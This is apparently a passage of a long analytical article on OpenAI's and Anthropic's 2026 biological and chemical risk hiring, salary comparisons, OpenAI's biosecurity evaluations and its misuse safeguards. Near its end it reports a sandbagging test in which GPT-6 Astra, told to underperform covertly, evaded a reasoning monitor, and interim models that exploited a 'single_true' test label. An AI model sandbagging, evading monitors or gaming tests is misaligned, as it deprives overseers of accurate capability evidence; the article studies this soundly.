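The Jerusalem Post was more careful, describing OpenAI's vacancy as one for "a researcher focused on biological and chemical risks" and attributing the requirements about weapons and dirty bombs (explosives that spread radioactive material) only to Anthropic. Like Semafor, it credited the BBC, so neither article independently confirms the other, and the advertisements themselves are better evidence.

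Euronews wrongly attributed to Anthropic OpenAI's phrase about work that leadership can trust during "high-stakes launches". The phrase appears in the general advertisement of January, in Cyber Daily's quotations and in the later copies of the March vacancy. Anthropic's advertisement does not discuss launches. These words best described what OpenAI wanted, so the error removed a central part of the OpenAI researcher's job from Euronews's description and made Anthropic's policy manager seem to be the one preparing evidence for launch decisions.

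The hiring was also less new than the coverage suggested. Cyber Daily reported on March 18 that Anthropic had posted its job on LinkedIn "roughly a week ago", but Anthropic had been advertising it since January 13, and Konrad had written about it in Upstarts Media on January 21. The LinkedIn post was probably a repeat. Anthropic was still looking in the spring, since another copy of the advertisement is dated April 28.

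The reports appeared during a dispute over military uses of AI. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic had turned down a deal with the US Department of Defense over fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI had accepted one.

The journalists' description "weapons expert" was understandable, because OpenAI's title made the job sound like one for a specialist and readers had to get well into the text to learn that it was for an engineer. But the description led readers to think that both companies were competing for the same kind of person, in which case OpenAI's much higher salary would look like a premium for knowledge of weapons.

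## The $455,000 salary and the comparison with Anthropic

OpenAI's researcher would have earned almost twice as much as Anthropic's policy manager only if OpenAI paid the top of its advertised range and Anthropic paid the bottom of its own. The midpoints of the two ranges are about 40% apart. Much of that gap seems to come from the difference between research and policy work, because both companies pay researchers more than policy staff. OpenAI doesn't seem to pay extra for knowledge of weapons, since its jobs that require it pay less than the March vacancy did.

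### Is it "almost double"?

The $455,000 salary reported for the OpenAI job in March 2026 is 1.86 times the bottom of Anthropic's range of $245,000 to $285,000 and 1.60 times the top. Cyber Daily's phrase "almost double" fits only the first ratio, which compares the highest salary for one job with the lowest for the other. That method would show a gap even between two jobs with the same pay range.

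A fairer comparison would include the bottom of OpenAI's range, but that can't be established for March. Cyber Daily gave only the top, and OpenAI has taken down the original advertisement. Later copies of the vacancy give different ranges. In early June 2026, OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, and Axios reported the same range on July 15. In another copy, which a job board had by August marked as closed, OpenAI offered $310,000 to $460,000.

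Neither of the later ranges ends at $455,000, so the March vacancy probably had a third range, unless the reported figure was slightly wrong. Both are $150,000 wide. If the March range was equally wide, it started at $305,000, but that is a guess.

Konrad had reported the same range for Anthropic in January, and Anthropic was still offering it in a copy dated April 28. The table compares this range with both of OpenAI's later ranges.

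| | Anthropic, January to April 2026 | OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Ratio | OpenAI, copy closed by August 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | $245,000 | $295,000 | 1.20 | $310,000 | 1.27 |
| Midpoint | $265,000 | $370,000 | 1.40 | $385,000 | 1.45 |
| Top | $285,000 | $445,000 | 1.56 | $460,000 | 1.61 |

The ratio of OpenAI's salaries to Anthropic's is higher at the top of the ranges than at the bottom because Anthropic's range is only $40,000 wide, so comparing "up to" figures favors OpenAI. But even the lowest salary in OpenAI's June range is $10,000 above Anthropic's highest.

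The $455,000 figure was also a smaller increase than the coverage might suggest, at about 3% above the top of the range OpenAI offered for much the same work in February 2025. The bottom of the range rose more, by $50,000 if the June 2026 range is the right one to use.

### Equity and bonuses

All these figures are base salaries, the fixed yearly pay before shares and bonuses. In its advertisement for a cybersecurity researcher, OpenAI wrote that total pay "also includes generous equity" and performance-related bonuses for eligible employees. The June copy of the March vacancy also mentions equity and bonuses. In an advertisement for a technical research job that was online in January 2026, Anthropic called the listed figure "expected base compensation" and wrote that the total package for full-time employees includes equity and may include incentive pay.

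Neither company put a value on the equity, which could be worth more than the salary. Accounts show that OpenAI's London employees get an average of £2.3 million each a year, according to LADbible's *OpenAI London employees get an average of £2.3m per person each year* (2026). *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, a May 2026 IBTimes UK article about another OpenAI vacancy, converts $445,000 to about £352,000. The London average is more than six times that, so shares probably make up most of it. But the average is poor evidence of what a new safety researcher in San Francisco would get, because it covers many kinds of job in another country and a few very large awards could have raised it.

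Equity could narrow or widen the pay gap. If both companies added shares worth $500,000 a year (an invented figure), total pay at the midpoints of the salary ranges would be $870,000 at OpenAI and $765,000 at Anthropic, and the gap would shrink from 40% to 14%. If OpenAI gave its researchers far more stock than Anthropic gave its policy managers, the gap would grow. The advertisements therefore support a comparison of salaries but not of total pay.

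### Research pay and policy pay

OpenAI was also hiring for a policy job in the same field that month. Its listing, *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026), dated March 7, asked for "strong domain expertise in chemistry, biology, biosecurity, or related fields". By May, OpenAI was offering $207,000 to $295,000 for the job, and the August version on its website, *Model Policy Manager*, gave the same range.

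This is the closest OpenAI equivalent to Anthropic's policy manager, and the midpoint of its range, $251,000, is $14,000 lower than Anthropic's. The top of the range equals the bottom of the June range for OpenAI's researcher. At the midpoints, the researcher earns 1.47 times as much as OpenAI's policy manager and 1.40 times as much as Anthropic's. Comparing the reported $455,000 with the bottom of OpenAI's policy range would also have supported a headline of "more than double", without mentioning Anthropic.

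Two other OpenAI jobs for subject experts fit the pattern:

- OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, online in June 2026, offered $261,000 to $290,000 and called for at least seven years of relevant experience or "equivalent depth".
- OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, also online in June, offered $158,400 to $320,000 for someone with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience.

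The red-teaming job was open to people working remotely anywhere in the United States, which may partly explain its low starting figure. OpenAI's advertisements for other jobs list "market location" among the factors that affect base pay. The top of the red-teaming range is still $125,000 below the top of the researcher's range.

Anthropic's closest match for OpenAI's researcher is a scientist who tests what models can do in biology and helps build safeguards. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), posted on April 24, offered $300,000 to $320,000. By July 15, Anthropic (2026) had widened the range to $300,000 to $405,000. Anthropic's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological Safety* (2026), listed six days later, had the same range.

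In July, OpenAI and Anthropic offered similar salaries for similar work. OpenAI's range started $5,000 lower, but its midpoint was 5% higher and its top was 10% higher. Anthropic's April range is closer in time to the March reports, and OpenAI's June range exceeds it by more, with a midpoint 19% higher and a top 39% higher. OpenAI may therefore have offered substantially more in March, at least to its best-paid researchers, and Anthropic may have mostly closed the gap by July.

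The midpoints for OpenAI's researcher and Anthropic's policy manager are $105,000 apart, and the salary of Anthropic's biology researcher lies between them. With the July figures, $17,500 of the gap is the difference between the two companies' researchers, and $87,500 is the difference between research and policy work at Anthropic. With the April figures, those differences are $60,000 and $45,000, respectively.

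Measured against OpenAI's policy manager job instead, the difference between research and policy pay is $119,000. This is more than the whole gap because OpenAI's policy job has a lower midpoint than Anthropic's. The type of work therefore accounts for between 43% and all of the gap. The estimate is rough, since midpoints of advertised ranges may be far from actual pay.

The remaining jobs in the comparison are technical or managerial. In August 2026, OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher to develop safeguards against extreme risks. In October, it offered $380,000 to $500,000 for a *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, to work on the risks of AI systems that speed up their own development. Anthropic offered $405,000 to $485,000 in early September for a *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, to lead its biology researchers.

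The next table puts all these jobs together. The last column covers knowledge of biology, chemistry or weapons.

| Job | Date of figure | Base salary | Subject knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy and expert review** | | | |
| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives policy | April 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | Ideally a doctorate and 5–8 years or more |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological policy | August 2026 | $207,000–$295,000 | Strong expertise |
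| OpenAI, biosecurity policy | June 2026 | $261,000–$290,000 | 7 years or more, or equivalent |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming | June 2026 | $158,400–$320,000 | 8 years or more |
| **Research and engineering** | | | |
| Anthropic, biological safety | July 2026 | $300,000–$405,000 | Doctorate or equivalent experience |
| OpenAI, the March vacancy | June 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | None specified |
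| OpenAI, risk mitigation | August 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | None specified |
| OpenAI, self-improvement safety | October 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | None specified |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity risks | November 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | None specified |
| **Leadership** | | | |
| OpenAI, chemical and biological research lead | By February 2026 | $460,000 | Nice to have |
| Anthropic, biological safety research manager | September 2026 | $405,000–$485,000 | Knowledge of modern biology |
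| OpenAI, head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 | Nice to have |

Axios repeated the mismatched comparison in July, comparing OpenAI's $295,000 to $445,000 with the "mid- to upper-$200Ks" for Anthropic's safety analyst jobs. Anthropic was advertising the better-paid biology research job that same day. The analyst figures still show that the chemical weapons post paid an ordinary salary for that type of work at Anthropic.

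### Was it a premium for dangerous knowledge?

The March vacancy required no CBRN experience and could pay well above $400,000, while the red-teaming specialist job, which required eight years of it, paid at most $320,000. This suggests that OpenAI was not paying extra for knowledge of weapons.

OpenAI's general job on the Preparedness team is a more direct test, because its description was almost the same as the March vacancy's. In June 2026, it offered $310,000 to $460,000, the same range as one copy of the March vacancy. The other copy's range, $295,000 to $445,000, also matches a job outside biology, OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), posted on March 13.

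OpenAI also used these two ranges for other safety jobs. *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) offered $310,000 to $460,000 in October 2025 for work on safety in the early stages of training a model. By June 2026, OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a job on the same team. OpenAI seems to have used a few standard ranges for its safety researchers, whatever risk they worked on.

In July 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* with both kinds of expertise, at $280,000 to $340,000. The ideal candidate would have worked with dangerous pathogens or on stopping the spread of chemical weapons, and would also know how to fine-tune language models. Anthropic called this "a rare combination". The technical research job it advertised in January 2026 did not require formal credentials and offered $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range was the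 same. The comparison shows no sign of a premium for the rarer skills, though the two advertisements are about six months apart.

There could be a smaller premium within the ranges. OpenAI's standard text on pay lists "job-related knowledge, skills, and experience" as reasons one hire may get more than another, so a microbiologist who could also program might have started nearer $445,000 than $295,000. A chemical weapons specialist might earn much more at Anthropic than in a previous job. Neither possibility would explain why OpenAI's advertised range was so far above Anthropic's.

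### The market for technical staff, and seniority

The going rate for machine-learning researchers is a better explanation. IBTimes UK described the pay range for OpenAI's self-improvement job, then $295,000 to $445,000, as "senior machine-learning engineer money at a frontier lab". OpenAI pays at least as much for technical work that has nothing to do with weapons. Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* that the highest-paid of OpenAI's 27 open robotics jobs in September was for a machine-learning engineer to build data systems for training.

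The changes in OpenAI's safety salaries during 2026 also fit this explanation. On February 19, OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for its cybersecurity researcher. By November the range was $380,000 to $500,000, though knowledge of cybersecurity was still only nice to have. The self-improvement job had the same increase between May and October. The new maximum for both jobs matched the $500,000 OpenAI was offering its robotics engineer.

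OpenAI may have raised pay for technical staff generally, or only in fields that had become more urgent. It had closed the biology vacancy by August, so there is no later salary for that job to check this against. Pay across the market may have changed between March and late 2026, which would affect any comparison of salaries from those dates.

The companies seem to pay these rates for technical research and engineering in general, not just machine-learning research. Anthropic told applicants for its July research engineering job, "You do not need to be an ML researcher today." It wanted strong scientific programmers with a deep knowledge of biology, and offered them up to $120,000 more than its chemical weapons policy manager. Both jobs were for subject experts, but only the engineering job was for people who would write the code, so subject expertise alone does not seem to be enough for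 the higher pay.

Seniority affects pay within research. Anthropic's manager of biology researchers starts at $405,000, where the range for those researchers ends. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $100,000 more than the highest reported salary for the March vacancy, $455,000. But it offered the research lead running its biological and chemical safeguards $460,000, only $5,000 more than that salary.

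Seniority explains the gap between the two reported jobs less convincingly. Anthropic paid less, even though it was the one that wanted long experience. OpenAI also called its chemical and biological policy job "a senior role", but the maximum salary for that job was the minimum for the researcher. The researcher's wide salary range suggests that OpenAI would consider people with very different amounts of experience. A relatively junior engineer hired at $295,000 would still have earned more than Anthropic's advertised maximum for a chemical weapons expert.

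## The tests of biological and chemical capability that the researcher would run

Most of OpenAI's published tests of biological risk are written exams. A model answers questions about laboratory work, and OpenAI compares its score with those of scientists who took the same exam. The researcher would maintain these exams and write new ones.

### The four tests in use in March 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking dates from March 5, 2026, less than two weeks before the vacancy made the news. In it, OpenAI described four tests, all about biology:

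- The virology test uses questions from SecureBio about experiments that have gone wrong, some with an image. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones.
- ProtocolQA Open-Ended covers well-known published procedures. Each question introduces an error and describes the bad result, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The research organization FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI removed the options to make them harder.
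- The tacit knowledge test is a multiple-choice exam that OpenAI created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It covers all five stages of OpenAI's biological threat model. The answers should be obscure to anyone who has not done the work or does not know people in the field.
- TroubleshootingBench covers procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online.

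In March, OpenAI presented the results mainly as charts with a sentence of comment. It published more numbers in July, with GPT-5.6, and in September, with GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the scores of the March model and GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's "indicative thresholds", the scores at which the company starts to be concerned.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
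|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 | 31% | Above 22.1% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | Below 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 65% (83.8% counting refusals as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | Slightly above earlier models | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra did worse on ProtocolQA than on TroubleshootingBench, although ProtocolQA should be easier, because its procedures are well known and its errors are, in OpenAI's word, "egregious". Human experts did find it easier, with a strong expert scoring 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI does not explain Astra's result. Perhaps the marking is too strict, or the answer key lists only one fix where several would work. Someone responsible for the scientific validity of the tests would want to find out, since ProtocolQA is the only one of the four on which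 Astra stayed below the threshold.

### One test from start to finish

OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and working out why an experiment failed. TroubleshootingBench is based on this view, and measures whether a model could take the place of the experienced colleague a beginner would ask for help in an ordinary laboratory.

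To create the questions, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics to write down procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each with a realistic mistake, such as mixing a sample badly, and a description of what went wrong as a result. After independent experts reviewed the material, OpenAI had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

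The answers are short pieces of text, and OpenAI does not say in its accounts of this test whether a person or an AI model marks them. SecureBio says it marks one of its own open-answer tests with a rubric that lists points an answer must contain and points it must not. The second list matters because a model can mention the right cause along with five wrong ones, which would be little use to a beginner.

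Twelve other experts with doctorates then took the test, and OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. That is roughly the third-best score of the twelve, so replacing one or two of the experts could have changed it noticeably. The threshold may be low because a virologist can do badly on a protein engineer's procedure and because methods vary between laboratories. A model could therefore pass the threshold and still do worse on a question than the scientist who wrote it.

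GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, which is 12 percentage points above the threshold. Luck in the choice of questions could explain some of that gap. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 7.8 percentage points for a score of 0.484 on 156 questions. On that calculation, Astra's score on a very large set of similar questions would probably be between 40.6% and 56.3%, and that whole range is above the threshold.

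That calculation treats the 156 questions as independent, but they come in groups of three about the same procedure, and a model that understands a procedure may get all three right. If the answers in each group were always all right or all wrong, the test would have only 52 independent questions. The margin would grow to 13.6 points, and the range would run from 34.8% to 62.0%, which includes the threshold. The true margin is presumably somewhere between the two. Astra probably beat the threshold, but this is less certain than a score given to two decimal places suggests.

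The margin matters more when comparing models. In July, OpenAI reported 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. The difference between Sol and Astra is less than one question, so it isn't evidence that Astra is better at this kind of work.

OpenAI then used the result in its launch decision. After adjusting for refusals, it found that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, and it decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It did not publish a rule for how many tests a model must pass. In March it had been more explicit about cybersecurity, where a model had to do well on all three tests to count as High, and even that was not sufficient. The biology decision depends more on judgment, and on the assumption that its tests measure the main obstacle.

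### How to count a refusal

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which makes their knowledge harder to measure. Astra's two scores on the tacit knowledge test, 63% and 90%, correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60 questions. The lower score counts refusals as wrong and is well below the 80% threshold, while the higher score counts them as right. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does with its own tests, gives 86%. The March model's result also depended on how refusals were counted.

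OpenAI describes the 90% as a conservative upper bound. This is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributed the jump in Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training. Someone comparing only those scores would overestimate how much biology the model had learned since July.

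It is better to test a version of the model that OpenAI has trained not to refuse, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls "railfree". OpenAI reports results from such versions in its tests for Critical capability. A refusal can still contain some help. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes said it would not help and then gave part of the answer.

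### Tests for Critical capability

The exams on laboratory problems cannot measure whether a model could help an expert create a new threat. OpenAI thinks the main obstacles to creating one include having creative ideas and designing a new pathogen. To test GPT-6 Astra's design skill, OpenAI gave the model experimental data and had it use software to predict results it had not seen.

One task, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, was to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and the threshold was 0.600. The two previous models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.528 and 0.529.

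The other three tasks were new and used unpublished data:

- Predicting how small changes affect the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.
- Predicting how well certain viruses enter the cells of different mammals. The best result was 0.45, from a helpful-only version, against a threshold of 0.75.
- Predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve over 30 days. The best result was 12.58, again from a helpful-only version. The threshold was 9.40, and lower scores are better.

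OpenAI called setting these thresholds "difficult" and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In July, it had justified setting such thresholds high because errors compound over the steps of a project. A five-step project succeeds 59% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time, but only 3% of the time if each step succeeds half the time.

The tasks are also easier than designing a pathogen, and none of them involves making one, so low scores are more informative than high ones. A model could score well and still lack many of the other skills needed. But if it cannot predict the effects of small changes to a well-studied protein, it is unlikely to be able to design something new and dangerous. However, low scores on design are little evidence of whether a model could overcome the other obstacle, which is having the idea in the first place.

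OpenAI began to look at that as well in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree model to search for dangerous ideas. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, and reported that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is the most direct evidence OpenAI has published on the question, but it comes from two people, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI is withholding the findings for safety reasons.

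Turner also quotes from three exploratory tests. In one, the model estimated whether 21 unpublished experiments would support their hypotheses. Another measured whether it could invent new methods in computational biology. In the third, the company Sequitur Research had it run a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms, with no human steering once a run had begun. The project would have taken several weeks in reality. This test is close to the second condition for Critical capability, under which a model completes the whole cycle by itself. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have.

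### What outside evaluators found

SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release with its own exams and tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 61% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also did slightly better on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological capability.

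These results are not fully independent of OpenAI's, because OpenAI's virology test uses SecureBio's questions. Two organizations using the same questions can check each other's procedures, but if the questions measure the wrong thing, both sets of results will be wrong.

SecureBio ran the virology test on GPT-5.5 at least ten times and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. That small margin shows that the model scores about the same each time it takes this test, but it doesn't cover how the model would do on other virology questions. The margin for that is about 5.5 points, using the formula above for 322 questions.

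SecureBio also sets practical computer tasks. In one, an AI agent reads published papers and tries to rebuild the biological AI models they describe. GPT-6.2 Astra's railfree version achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the task.

SecureBio's specialists also question the models directly. Three of them, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours with early versions of GPT-5.5. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that closely resembled those in a real, unpublished follow-up study. SecureBio thought the model would be less helpful to novices because it tended to stay general on risky topics, but that experienced people might still benefit from its advice on research direction. It reached a similar view of GPT-5.6, which it said could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little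 computing experience. These testers worried more about experienced people than about novices, the group that the definition of High concerns.

### Chemistry gets no published test of its own

OpenAI named ten tests in the biological and chemical part of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, including two that it was retiring. All ten are about biology, as are SecureBio's tests. In March and in September, OpenAI repeated its framework's reason for focusing on biology, which is that biological threats are potentially more severe.

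OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, shows the imbalance especially clearly. OpenAI included medicinal chemistry among the *beneficial* capabilities it tested, while the risk tests listed under "Biological and Chemical" cover laboratory procedures, biological knowledge, viruses and proteins.

How well biology tests predict a model's ability in chemistry depends on what an attacker would find difficult. A model that is good at following a long procedure, noticing that a step has failed and finding the cause in a virology laboratory is probably fairly good at the same tasks in a chemistry laboratory. But questions about growing viruses do not measure skills specific to chemistry, such as planning a synthesis and handling products that are dangerous to the person making them.

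OpenAI may have unpublished chemistry tests, and its safeguards cover chemical threats regardless of test results. Still, the person hired under the title "Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks" could reasonably have started by filling the gap in published chemistry tests.

### How tests go stale

OpenAI believes two of its four exams, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. It is considering retiring both. In July, GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both exams, which OpenAI thought could be noise.

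TroubleshootingBench's real ceiling may be far below 100%, which could explain this even though a score of 48% seems to leave plenty of room. Some questions may lack the information needed to answer them, and some answer keys may be wrong or too narrow. The models may instead have stopped improving at this kind of problem. Telling these explanations apart would mean going through the failed questions one by one with a specialist.

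To stop models from answering from memory, OpenAI uses unpublished material, including the tacit knowledge questions and the experiments behind its newer tests. The procedures in ProtocolQA, however, are public. Recall helped GPT-6 Astra in a hacking test, where it failed to exploit the software flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different known flaw from memory. SecureBio has written a second version of its virology test that is harder to pass using shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the old version and 57.7% on the new one, which is good evidence that shortcuts do not explain its score.

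OpenAI has retired two of the tests. In one, the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a label in the testing software that contained the words "single_true". In the other, the marking relied on another AI model's predictions, so a high score could have come from imitating that model's mistakes.

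Ordinary errors are harder to notice. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had configured the test wrongly. It has also changed how it describes the biology tests. It called 22.1% the *median* expert score on the virology test in March and the *mean* in July. It described the 54% for ProtocolQA first as a consensus score and later as the 80th percentile. The virology test had 350 questions in the March and July system cards and 322 in September. These changes don't affect a launch decision, but they make it hard for an outsider to compare successive models.

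Poor documentation is common in the industry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports against the STREAM reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part, and 8 of 22 for another set of biological questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. OpenAI's September 2026 system card is much fuller than the March card, with scores for every test and reasons for most thresholds.

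A model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this by telling it to. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

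This test measured what Astra could do when instructed, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had deliberately underperformed on its biology exams. Its high scores on three of those exams are some reassurance. The low scores on the Critical tests deserve more suspicion, because OpenAI hopes for low scores there and a model hiding its ability would also produce them.

### What novices achieved in a real laboratory

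Even an accurate score on a perfect exam would not show whether a person could use the model's knowledge. The best public evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science.

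The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen 77 of them had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, were switched off. The other 76 participants had only the internet.

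Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models did not noticeably improve novices' chances, but with just nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The data are compatible with AI users being between about a quarter and 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others.

The results on individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the models. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They call this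 a modest benefit, which seems fair, though the range also includes no benefit.

Models that beat experts in exams helped so little because the participants had trouble getting accurate answers out of them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were often wrong when a task required specific genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a person's hands should be doing. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think the models were less useful, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

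An exam question also makes the model's task easier, because an expert has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them clearly. A novice may not realize that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that would have revealed the cause.

It's hard to say how far these results apply to a real attacker. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the participants were given, but might have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive. The bigger problem is that the trial ended in August 2025, and SecureBio's exams suggest that models have improved considerably since then. A repeat with current models could produce different results.

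OpenAI gave its first High rating, as a precaution, in July 2025, while this trial was under way. The trial's results, which appeared in February 2026, suggest that models of that generation gave novices at most a modest advantage. OpenAI says further laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its conclusion that newer models should be rated High. It mentions earlier studies of this kind as part of its evidence but gives no results from them in its accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

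### Does testing put weapons information into AI systems?

Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher, was among those who objected in March 2026 that this kind of work puts information about weapons into AI systems. The objection applied to Anthropic's job as well as OpenAI's.

Testing a model does not teach it the answers. Training stores what a model learns in its parameters, numbers that stay the same during a test. A model that does well had already learned the relevant information, or could work it out or look it up. Without the test, the model would have the same abilities, but OpenAI would not know about them.

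Unlike testing, training on hazardous material changes a model's parameters. Testers have good reason not to train a model on their questions, because the test would then be worthless. Keeping the questions out of training serves both OpenAI, which wants valid results, and the public, which wants this material kept out of models. Tests can also help developers decide what to leave out of training data. SecureBio designed a set of 542 prompts partly for this purpose, sorted into those a model should answer and those it should refuse.

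The objection is stronger when applied to what the testing produces. Someone has to write difficult questions about weapons-related biology, with correct answers, and store them. Testers also need models that do not refuse, which would be more useful to a thief than the public versions. And if a company kept the records of these tests and later trained a model on them by mistake, the information really would end up in that model.

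OpenAI discloses little about how it handles these risks. It says it created the tacit knowledge questions in-house with its partners and has not published them. The two pandemic experts worked in what it calls a secure environment, with "no sharing of details beyond the testing group". It has encrypted the stored versions of Astra and tightened access to them, mainly because of the model's hacking ability.

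OpenAI is vaguer about training data. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last category is broad enough to include material written for tests, though nothing suggests that OpenAI trains on such material. In its short account of Astra's training data, OpenAI mentions filtering to reduce personal information but not to reduce hazardous biology or chemistry. It could answer much of the objection by stating that it keeps test material out of training and explaining how it checks.

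## The safeguards that follow from the tests, and the other jobs that maintain them

Once OpenAI treats a model as High in biology and chemistry, it must put safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders can use the model. Designing them is hard because the tests used for a High rating mostly measure whether a model can explain failed experiments, and vaccine researchers need that help as much as an attacker would. OpenAI restricts this help for the general public and offers more of it to vetted scientists.

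### From a borderline question to a ban

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the "dual-use" help that OpenAI restricts, meaning help that could serve either medicine or a weapon. A researcher at a small vaccine company might have an innocent reason to ask ChatGPT for such help, but the model can't verify that reason.

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains its models to limit their help with high-risk laboratory work that is a common step towards a biological weapon, and with dual-use research into dangerous agents. The models need not refuse outright. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", answers that help as far as its policy allows and leave out the rest. The vaccine researcher might get a general explanation of why virus experiments fail, without the specific fix. For users it has flagged as high-risk, OpenAI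 can switch Astra to a stricter setting that covers a wider range of dual-use questions.

Automated monitors also check every conversation, in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive subjects. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then checks the answer against a list of threat categories and blocks it if the category is high-risk. The fast classifier presumably goes first because running the safety reasoner on every conversation would cost too much.

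For higher-risk uses, another monitor checks the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Some patterns in these numbers tend to come before harmful content. When the monitor detects one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. The vaccine researcher might see the reply stop and then either continue or disappear.

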